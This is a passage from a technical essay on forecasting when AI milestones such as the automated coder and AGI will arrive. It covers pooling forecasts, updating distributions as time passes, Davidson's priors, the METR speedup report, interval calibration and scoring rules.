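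The geometric mean of odds can be practical when there are few forecasters. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, published its members' forecasts for AGI, and a reader fitted a gamma distribution to each one and pooled them using this method. The pooled forecast gave AGI a 28 percent chance by 2030, 59 percent by 2050 and 89 percent by 2100, with a median of 2043. The reader found this similar to the group's own aggregate. The 2100 figure is less reliable than the others because gamma distributions assign no probability to AGI never arriving.

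### Adding judgment to the models

The same rules apply to pooling models, though a forecaster who built the models usually knows some of their faults. Lifland trusted his benchmarks-and-gaps model more than his time-horizon model, but Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast gives no numerical weights for the two models.

Under all four rules, the pooled median lies between the medians of the inputs. Whatever the missing weights were, it could therefore be no later than December 2028, the median from benchmarks and gaps, the slower model in April 2025. Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030, so judgment about factors outside the models added at least a year. The 10th percentile also moved later, from 2025 to 2026, so this judgment did not simply widen the distribution.

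One way to make such a judgment explicit is to add a branch in which the model is wrong:

F(t) = (1 − v) · F_model(t) + v · F_wrong(t),

where v is the probability that the model is badly wrong. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and the forecaster would put it at 10 percent if the model turned out to be useless. A v of 20 percent then lowers the chance to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, which makes the end of 2030 the new median. A critic can dispute the 20 percent or the 10 percent, while a bare statement that the median is 2030 offers nothing to dispute.

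### Three ways to date the automated coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to pool methods inside its model. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute it takes to build an automated coder. Until then the forecasters had derived this from the time horizon alone, although they didn't know which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

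#### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In a simplified version, that quantity doubles at a constant rate:

time needed = D · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and D the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D. That makes log₂ 19, or 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028.

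This method is attractive because U has little effect on the result. Using the full model's median of 32 for U instead of 20 adds less than 4 months. By contrast, raising the required time horizon from one month to 1,200 years in the older model added more than five years under exponential growth.

But the forecast depends heavily on the uplift, u. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and METR thought its result was too low because people who find AI useful were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, the automated coder would be 13 months away if uplift today were 4 and 44 months away if it were 1.04.

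The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. The forecasters lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. The comparison is also unreliable because the 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. A few very high answers would raise a geometric mean but not a median. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who think the doubling time is longer.

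One reader of the update objected to the whole approach because speeding up human programmers, however much, doesn't show that AI can work without them. The objection has merit. If 5 percent of the work still needs a human and AI does the rest instantly, the uplift is 20, but a company that fired its programmers would finish nothing. The full model partly avoids this problem because it doesn't set a required uplift. It assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is fitted to today's uplift and its growth, then used to estimate the point where AI can do all the tasks. That estimate depends on the shape of the curve near its end, where there are no data yet.

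#### Revenue

The revenue method relates the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. They expect growth to slow soon, and their medians for the current rate are five- to sevenfold a year. At those rates, each tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12.

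Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to coding. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and the method leaves out both.

#### What their agreement is worth

The model runs each method separately and combines the results in a weighted mixture, which is a linear pool. Each forecaster sets the weights, and they give uplift the most weight because its requirement is clearer than the others' and its growth looks closer to exponential than the time horizon's.

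All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident than the model. He had to make that adjustment by hand because a mixture of distributions is never narrower than those distributions are on average, however closely they agree.

Agreement between independent methods would justify much more confidence. Suppose each of three methods gave a median of 2 years and an 80 percent interval of 8 months to 6 years. If their errors were independent, combining them as separate measurements would narrow the interval to about 1.1 to 3.8 years. But the three methods share most of the model, including its projections of computing power, staff and algorithms, and differ only in how they find the capability level at which the automated coder arrives. If computing power grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be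 too early.

The same people also chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. Kokotajlo was therefore about right to make only a small adjustment.

### Do the adjustments hide the weights?

All three forecasters adjusted the model's output. Kokotajlo narrowed the distribution slightly and moved the automated coder one month earlier, because progress had been about 75 percent as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that pace would put the milestone in mid-2027. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't treat separately. He made a smaller correction for mistakes than in 2025 because he considers the new model better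 tested.

The objection to such adjustments is that they can undo the benefit of having a model. A reader can inspect every input and still not know why the final date differs from the model's output, and a forecaster can adjust an unwelcome result back to what they believed before. According to the December 2025 disclaimer on Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, judgment is unavoidable because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". The inputs are already largely judgments, and publishing a model's output unchanged despite a known fault would also be misleading.

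That reply justifies making adjustments but not leaving them vague, and Halstead shows that they can be precise. He lowered the model's probabilities for the automated coder from 70 to 60 percent by January 2030 and from nearly 90 to 80 percent by January 2035, then carried the change through to later milestones by reweighting the simulated runs. Roughly, runs in which the automated coder arrives before 2030 get a weight of 0.86 (60/70), those in which it arrives between 2030 and 2035 get a weight of 1, and those in which it arrives later get a weight of 2. This preserves any link in the model between a late automated coder and the speed of progress afterwards.

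He also adjusted the time from the automated coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing hardware, and he thinks this help would make a wait of five years or more quite unlikely. He therefore capped this step in each run at two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability. He also gave each run a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for bottlenecks that the model might leave out.

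He published the procedure, so readers can check whether it does what he wanted. Two of the four limits, ten years and infinity, still allow a wait of more than five years. The adjustment therefore only halves the probability of such a wait, and if that probability was high in the original model, the wait would still be far from "quite unlikely" afterwards.

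## Updating the distribution as time passes

A forecast goes out of date even if nothing happens, because each month that passes without the milestone rules out a date to which the forecaster had given some probability.

### Removing the elapsed probability

Suppose s years have passed without the milestone. The forecast had put a probability of F(s) on those years. That probability is now zero, and the rest has to add up to 1 again, so the forecaster divides it by what remains:

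P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)), for t > s.

The denominator is the survival probability S(s), the probability the forecast originally assigned to a wait longer than s. The remaining dates keep their relative probabilities, so if year 8 was twice as likely as year 12, it remains twice as likely.

If the event has not happened by time s, the new median is the time when the original survival probability S falls to half of S(s). For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a lognormal with an 80 percent interval of 1.5 to 10 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. After five years, S is 36.5 percent, so the new median is the time when S falls to 18.25 percent. This happens at Z = 0.906, or e^(1.354 + 0.740 × 0.906) = 7.6 years from the start.

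| Years without arrival | Probability removed | Median date | Median remaining wait | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | year 3.9 | 3.9 years | 1.5 to 10 |
| 2 | 19% | year 4.6 | 2.6 years | 2.4 to 10.9 |
| 5 | 63% | year 7.6 | 2.6 years | 5.4 to 14.6 |
| 10 | 90% | year 13.1 | 3.1 years | 10.5 to 21.7 |

The median date moves later in every row. At first it moves by less than the time that has passed, so the remaining wait shrinks, but after year 5 it moves by more, so the wait grows. The answer "two and a half years away" follows from the same original distribution in both year 2 and year 5, though a forecaster who repeats it may seem to have learned nothing.

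Elapsed time must be measured in the distribution's own unit, here years of human-only work. If AI speeds up research fivefold, ten calendar months count as about four of those years.

The wider the lognormal, the sooner the remaining wait starts to grow. Lifland estimated that reaching the required cost and speed would take 1 to 48 months, with a median of 6.9. After 12 such months without success, the median remaining wait would be 16 months.

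### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of arrival per unit of time, given that the milestone has not arrived yet:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)),

where f is the density. If the hazard is constant, T has an exponential distribution and the expected remaining wait never changes. A rising hazard shortens the remaining wait and a falling one lengthens it.

A lognormal's hazard rises and then falls. For the interval of 1.5 to 10 years, it is 10 percent per year at the end of year 1 and 22 percent at the end of year 2. It peaks at 28 percent after about four and a half years, then drops to 24 percent by year 10 and 17 percent by year 20.

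The formula for the lognormal explains the shape:

h(t) = λ(z) / (σt), with z = (ln t − μ)/σ,

where λ is the hazard of the standard normal. λ always rises, because a normal distribution has thin tails. But a year is a smaller and smaller fraction of the time already elapsed, and the factor 1/t eventually wins. In terms of research, an early arrival is unlikely because the work takes time, while a very long wait suggests that the problem is harder than the forecaster thought.

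A Weibull distribution with the same 80 percent interval as the lognormal has a hazard that never stops rising. After ten years without arrival, its median remaining wait is 1.8 years, compared with 3.1 for the lognormal. Forecasters choosing between curves that fit their stated points equally well can ask how much longer they would expect to wait if arrival had not happened after ten years.

### Reweighting the branches

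In a mixture, waiting also changes the weights of the branches. If branch i has weight wᵢ and survival probability Sᵢ(s), its new weight is

wᵢSᵢ(s) / Σ wⱼSⱼ(s).

A branch that expected an early arrival loses weight to the others. For the branches behind the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, the weights change like this:

| Time without arrival | No delay | 1 to 4 years | 2 to 15 years |
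|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step begins | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| A moment after it begins | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| 2 years | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| 4 years | 0% | 6% | 94% |

At four years, the middle branch has a survival probability of 10 percent and the slow branch 65.5 percent. Multiplying each by its branch's prior weight gives 0.025 and 0.393, so the middle branch has 6 percent of their sum.

The mixture's median is then year 7.5, a further wait of 3.5 years, while the single lognormal of 1.5 to 10 years gives a further wait of only 2.5 years. At the start, both had a median of 3.9 years for a nonzero time, so an approximation that was good enough on the day of the forecast may not be when somebody updates the forecast.

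Two scenarios with the same distribution of times lose weight at the same rate as time passes. The 60 percent branch combines two such scenarios, a shortage of computing power and an unsolved scientific problem, so the forecaster cannot learn by waiting which one is causing the delay.

As time passes without AGI, earlier dates are ruled out, so the share of probability on "never" or "not in this century" can only grow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median answers imply a 40 percent chance of agreed AGI by 2050 and a 20 percent chance that it does not come before 2100. If 2050 passes without it, the 20 percent becomes 20/60, or a third, and the median arrival date moves from about 2057 to about 2082, by linear interpolation. If 2065 also passes without it, the share reaches one half.

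### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a forecast from the fact that AGI had not arrived. He introduced it in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, which defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, and dates the field of AI from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth.

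The method treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown probability p of producing AGI. In the simplest version, every calendar year is a trial, and all of them so far have failed. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the trials begin, the chance of success after n failures is

1 / (n + 2).

After the 64 years without AGI from 1957 to 2020, Laplace's rule of succession gives AGI a 1.5 percent chance of arriving in the next year and a 20 percent chance of arriving in the 16 years to 2036. But applied in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 98.5 percent chance of arriving by 2020, which is more confidence than anyone should have had then.

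The generalized rule replaces the uniform prior with a beta distribution, which behaves as if the forecaster had already seen v successes and b failures before the trials began. The chance of success after n real failures is

v / (v + b + n).

Laplace's rule has v = b = 1. If v = 1 and b is larger, the probability of success on the first trial, 1/(1 + b), is lower. After n trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(b + n + m).

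| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

These calculations use yearly trials with v = 1. When the first-trial probability is low, it matters much more than the starting date. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the resulting probability only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. With Laplace's rule, the same change raises it from 20 to 43 percent.

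Because p is unknown, the forecast is a mixture of branches, each with a constant hazard. Each failure moves weight towards the branches with a low p, so the overall hazard falls each year. Davidson also considered trials measured in researcher-years or in the computing power used to develop AI. These trials accumulate faster as the field grows, so the chance per calendar year can rise even while the chance per trial falls.

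One of his extensions puts weights on several versions of the rule and updates them the same way as the weights on branches. If Laplace's rule and a version with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 start with equal weights, 64 failures reduce the weight of Laplace's rule to about 2 percent, because under that rule AGI would probably have arrived much earlier.

His central estimate was about 8 percent by 2036, and other plausible choices gave 1 to 18 percent. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's illustrated summary, called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability anyone could state. That is a fair criticism of any precise figure. The table shows that the result depends largely on the first-trial probability, which has to be based on something other than the record of failures, such as how often ambitious research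 programs reach their goal.

The 8 percent estimate is now out of date. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, six more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for when all tasks could be automated moved from 2060 to 2047, a change that one more year without AGI cannot explain.

### Waiting and news

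News enters through Bayes' rule. For dates after today, the new density is proportional to

f(t) · P(E | T = t),

where E is the news and the second factor is how likely that news would be if the milestone were going to arrive at t. Mere waiting is the special case in which this factor is 0 for past dates and 1 for all future ones.

If time passes and the event has not happened, that alone cannot move any percentile earlier. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and his 10th percentile was 2026. Suppose his forecast was a lognormal passing through the middle of both years. If he had learned nothing by November 2026 except that no superhuman coder had arrived, his median would then be in the autumn of 2031. When a forecaster's median moves earlier, the reason must be news about AI, a change of method or a change in what the forecaster is predicting.

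New evidence should narrow the distribution on average, but it may sometimes widen it. A reader asked whether a year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when the automated coder would arrive, and a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog said that it should in expectation. But if timelines turned out longer, the reply said, the forecast might become less certain because the probability would spread over more years.

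### From April 2025 to April 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to separate these causes. The table gives their all-things-considered medians. The coding milestone is the superhuman coder in the April 2025 forecasts and the automated coder, which is easier to reach, in forecasts from January 2026 onward. TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) is AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

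| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, coding | Lifland, coding | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | – | – | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the argument behind the benchmarks-and-gaps model convinced him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the scenario centered on 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median fell from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 that December, as early versions of the models gave shorter timelines, and AIs scored higher on RE-Bench,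 than he had expected.

Both medians then moved later over the rest of 2025. AI Futures Project says Lifland changed his in July because of corrections to the model and "downlift", evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He changed it again in November because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 around the time of a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and by November thought that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. So Lifland's four-year delay came largely from better modelling, and only a small part of it came from the passage of time.

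In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of this. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had switched to a new version of METR's time horizons and added data for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from 3 years to 1, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

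By a rough calculation that assumes exponential growth, the changes to Kokotajlo's inputs would more than account for the shift in his forecast. Shortening the doubling time by 1.5 months saves 15 months over ten doublings, and lowering the requirement by a factor of three removes 1.6 doublings, or another 6 months. Superexponential growth would make both effects smaller.

Opus 4.6 affects this calculation in two ways. Adding its measured time horizon to the trend shortens the doubling time, and its impressiveness lowers the requirement. Counting both is legitimate if Kokotajlo saw the model do work he would not have expected from its time horizon. Otherwise, he counted the same evidence twice.

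The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated AI research even sooner. It noted that if nobody at these companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. It follows that learning that some of them do expect one should raise the probability at least slightly.

Lifland's median date for a coding milestone was 2030 in April 2025. A year later, his median was mid-2030 for an easier coding milestone, which implies slower progress than he had expected in 2025.

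### August and November 2026

In August the group said its timelines were slightly shorter. It now also assumed that nothing slows AI down. If its earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns, that change would move the forecast earlier even without any news about AI.

A reader of the update quoted the percentiles of Kokotajlo's uplift method, which had half the weight in his model. For the automated coder, the median was October 2027 and the 80 percent interval ran from November 2026 to May 2031. For the superhuman AI researcher, the median was November 2028 and the interval ran from April 2027 to September 2036. When time is measured from the day of the forecast, the percentiles for the automated coder fit a lognormal distribution almost exactly. If August 2027 passes without an automated coder, that alone will move the median to about the end of 2028.

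The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25 to 23 percent since April, and that his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, although his timelines were shorter overall. The middle of a distribution can move earlier while its early end loses probability. The August model included the training a company must do before it can use better algorithms, which made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely.

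#### The METR report

The largest change came on 10 November. Five days earlier, METR had published a report by four of its researchers, who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is close to 2^0.8. In their most aggressive forecast from August, the probability of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent.

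Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 percent, and Lifland's median was around 2030. All the forecasters now expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

One method keeps the AI Futures Model's simulated runs in which the speedup matches METR's estimate and discards the rest. This applies Bayes' rule to a Monte Carlo simulation. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the median later, because it selects runs in which the speedup has grown more slowly.

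The simpler methods give less extreme dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in research judgment gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. Extending the automation levels that Anthropic reports gives late 2027, and extending the speedup that employees report gives mid-2028.

Filtering is risky when so few runs pass, because the result then depends on the tail of the original distribution, which the forecasters had little reason to get right. Strict filtering also treats the measurement as exact. Suppose a forecaster gives 4 percent to a fast world and 96 percent to a slow one. If METR's finding is 20 times as likely in the fast world, the probability of the fast world rises to 45 percent. If the finding is only 5 times as likely there, because METR could easily be wrong, the probability rises to 17 percent. A result this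 unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

#### How much should the report count?

The public cannot judge how reliable METR's estimate is. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

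Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were updating too quickly. He points out that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines often expect the delay to come later, in collecting data from other fields. METR's evidence would look the same whether that delay is one year or twenty, so by Bayes' rule it should leave their distribution for the later step unchanged. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, in which case AI accounts for less than 80 percent of it.

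Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence of slower progress. On real work inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AIs complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart would predict. METR had measured Anthropic's pace by scores on well-specified tests, which Naam argues favor tidy tasks. Both findings can be true, since they concern different companies and different kinds of work. But a forecaster who updates on METR's report should update on OpenAI's data too.

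thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought that much of it came months late, because the AI companies had already been describing a faster pace. Probability theory supports the complaint. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold after the news, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Someone who expects a report to raise their figure from 30 to 60 percent with probability one half, and otherwise to leave it unchanged, should be at 45 percent already.

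The combined evidence justifies a large shift towards earlier dates for the superhuman AI researcher and a smaller one for TED-AI. The exact month of the new median is not very reliable while it depends so heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't check.

### When a 10th percentile has passed

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic took four forecasts of when a superhuman coder would arrive from their two models, and all four had a 10th percentile in 2025. No superhuman coder had arrived by the end of that year. Their own all-things-considered forecasts had 10th percentiles in 2026.

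This is weak evidence against the forecasts, because they gave this outcome a 90 percent chance. A sceptic who had put only 1 percent on 2025 did slightly better, having given the outcome 99 percent, or 1.1 times as much. Someone who trusted the sceptic and a model equally at the start should now trust the sceptic 52 to 48. The four passed percentiles are not four independent tests, because the forecasts shared much of their reasoning and most of them would have failed or succeeded together.

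Anyone who still uses one of these distributions has to remove the probability it assigned to dates that have passed without the event, then rescale the rest to total 100 percent. If 10 percent was on those dates, an original 50 percent chance of the event by some later date becomes (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90, or 44 percent.

How close AIs came to superhuman coding in 2025 is more informative than the fact that the date passed. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, was still almost four years away. If AIs had nearly reached superhuman coding in 2025, his forecast should have been much shorter by then. His long forecast and the programming error that had made the original models too fast are better reasons than the missed date to think the models' early tails were too thick.

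## Checking the intervals and reporting the result

A forecaster is calibrated if about four in five of their 80 percent intervals contain the outcome, so nobody can tell from one outcome whether an 80 percent interval was wide enough.

Checking calibration takes a fair number of resolved intervals. A calibrated forecaster with five 80 percent intervals has a 26 percent chance of missing two or more outcomes. With 20 intervals, that forecaster has only a 3 percent chance of catching 12 or fewer, while a forecaster whose intervals catch half of all outcomes has an 87 percent chance.

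### How often stated intervals contain the answer

Psychologists run this test with questions whose answers they already know. In the usual design, which Moore and Healy describe in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, participants see a question such as "How long is the Nile River?" and give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time. Moore and Healy call this error overprecision and trace the result to Alpert and Raiffa's 1982 study.

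Soll and Klayman looked for the cause in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004), using questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. One possible cause is that people vary the width of their ranges at random. Suppose half of somebody's 80 percent intervals are half as wide as they should be, and the rest are one and a half times as wide. The average width is right, but if errors are normally distributed, the narrow intervals contain 48 percent of the answers and the wide ones 95 percent, or 71 percent overall. Soll and Klayman found that such variation can contribute, but that the main cause was ranges that were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40 percent as wide as necessary. Under the same assumption about errors, an 80 percent interval that narrow contains the answer 39 percent of the time.

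How people are asked for an interval greatly affects how often it contains the truth. In one experiment, 80 percent intervals contained the truth 39 percent of the time when people stated a single range. They did so 57 percent of the time when people gave the two ends separately, as one number they were 90 percent sure was too low and another they were 90 percent sure was too high.

*How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts did better still. They gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80 percent intervals contained the true value 68 percent of the time.

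Haran developed another method for a dissertation on overprecision. It divides the whole range of possible values into bins, and the participant gives a probability for each. This reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. The method suits AI timelines because the bins can include "after 2100" and "never", which a person asked for two dates can easily forget.

### Correcting σ

Suppose a forecaster's 80 percent intervals catch only a share h of the outcomes. If the errors in ln T are normal and the medians are right on average, σ has to grow by the factor

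k = 1.2816 / Φ⁻¹((1 + h)/2),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a cumulative probability into a value of Z. For a hit rate of 50 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.6745 and k is 1.9. The table applies the correction to Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval of 1.5 to 10 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. Nobody has measured the hit rate of their intervals, so the rows only show what each rate would imply.

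| Hit rate of stated 80 percent intervals | k | Corrected 80 percent interval | Chance of less than 1 year | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.5 to 10 years | 3% | 1% |
| 68% | 1.3 | 1.1 to 13 years | 8% | 4% |
| 57% | 1.6 | 0.8 to 18 years | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.6 to 23 years | 17% | 12% |
| 39% | 2.5 | 0.4 to 42 years | 23% | 19% |

The median is 3.9 years in every row. With a hit rate of 50 percent, the chance of a step shorter than a year is five times as high as the forecasters stated, and the chance of a step longer than 20 years is nine times as high.

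This correction works better on a finished distribution than on each of its inputs. For example, Lifland's estimate of 1 to 48 months for reaching the required cost and speed has a mean of 22 months. Multiplying σ by 1.9 raises the mean to 425 months, or 35 years, and a simulation that adds up six such gaps would produce absurd totals in many runs.

The formula also assumes that misses fall evenly on both sides of the interval. If outcomes keep arriving before the lower bound, μ is wrong as well as σ, and widening the interval around the same median only partly corrects the forecast. In a reply printed with the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says research generally shows that no mathematical fix works consistently, though changing how people think about the question might help a lot.

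### Do these experiments apply to AI timelines?

Years of studying AI may reduce a forecaster's overconfidence less than one might expect. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and UC San Diego students for ranges on questions about both the IT industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one topic and not on the other. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

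Disagreement among AI experts also suggests that individual experts' intervals are too narrow. Murphy and colleagues found that this disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. If the pooled distribution is right, all the curves are normal, and each member's own uncertainty has the same variance as the disagreement between members, then a typical member's 80 percent interval contains the outcome only 54 percent of the time. This is because the interval allows for the member's own uncertainty but not for the difference between that member's forecast and everyone else's.

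People can disagree and all be calibrated if each knows something the others don't. Such differences in knowledge are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Many AI forecasters, however, know this literature and widen their intervals on purpose, so multiplying those intervals by 1.9 corrects the same error twice. Participants also half remember the answers to general-knowledge questions, which may lead them to give narrower ranges than they would for a question about 2050. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, so nobody knows the right factor. A value of k between 1.3 and 1.9 seems reasonable for an interval that someone entered directly, and a smaller value for a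 forecast that already allows for errors in its model.

### Two scoring rules

Hit rates alone reward vagueness, because an interval from tomorrow to the year 3000 will nearly always contain the actual date. A scoring rule rewards precision as well as accuracy.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln p.

The log score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Its expected value is the negative of the log loss from curve fitting, so forecasters who exaggerate or hedge lower their own expected score.

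The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole cumulative curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual date x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ x])² dt.

CRPS is measured in years, and lower is better. When the forecast uses yearly bins and only the year of arrival counts, the integral becomes a sum of the squared gaps at the end of each year.

Here are three invented forecasts for a milestone that arrives in year 3.

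| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% | −1.61 | 0.36 years |
| Ben | 40% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% | −1.61 | 0.54 years |
| Cleo | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −∞ | 1.00 year |

Ana's cumulative probabilities are 10, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent, and the correct ones are 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100. Her CRPS is therefore 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36. Ana and Ben have the same log score because both gave year 3 a probability of 20 percent. Ana has the better CRPS because she put more of her remaining probability close to year 3. Cleo named a single year and missed by one, so her CRPS is 1, the size of her error. No later success can make up for her log score, because she gave year 3 a probability of zero.

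For a smooth distribution, the log score normally uses the density at the actual date. This fails when the forecast has a point mass, because the density there is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, gave a 15 percent chance that the step to a superhuman AI researcher takes no time. If the step did take no time, they would get an infinitely good score, and so would somebody who had put only 1 percent there. The solution is to divide time into bins, with "no delay" as one of them, and score the probability of the bin that contains the outcome. The scores are then ln 0.15 = −1.9 and ln 0.01 = −4.6. Every forecaster has to use the same bins, because wider bins contain more probability.

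CRPS works for a forecast with a point mass at zero but fails for one with a point mass at "never". If a forecast levels off at 95 percent and the milestone arrives, the gap of 0.05 between the forecast and the outcome never closes, so the integral is infinite. The scorer has to end the integral at a fixed date, such as 2100.

The log score also helps a forecaster decide whether to widen an interval. Suppose σ is either right or too small by a factor of 1.9. Increasing σ by that factor lowers the score by 0.28 points on average if σ was right, while leaving it alone lowers the score by 0.66 on average if it was too small. Of these two options, widening is better whenever the chance that σ is too small exceeds 30 percent.

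### Testing forecasters on shorter questions

Each forecaster will get only one score for predicting when a superhuman coder arrives, and it will come too late to be useful. The alternative is to score the same forecasters on questions about AI that resolve within a year or two.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

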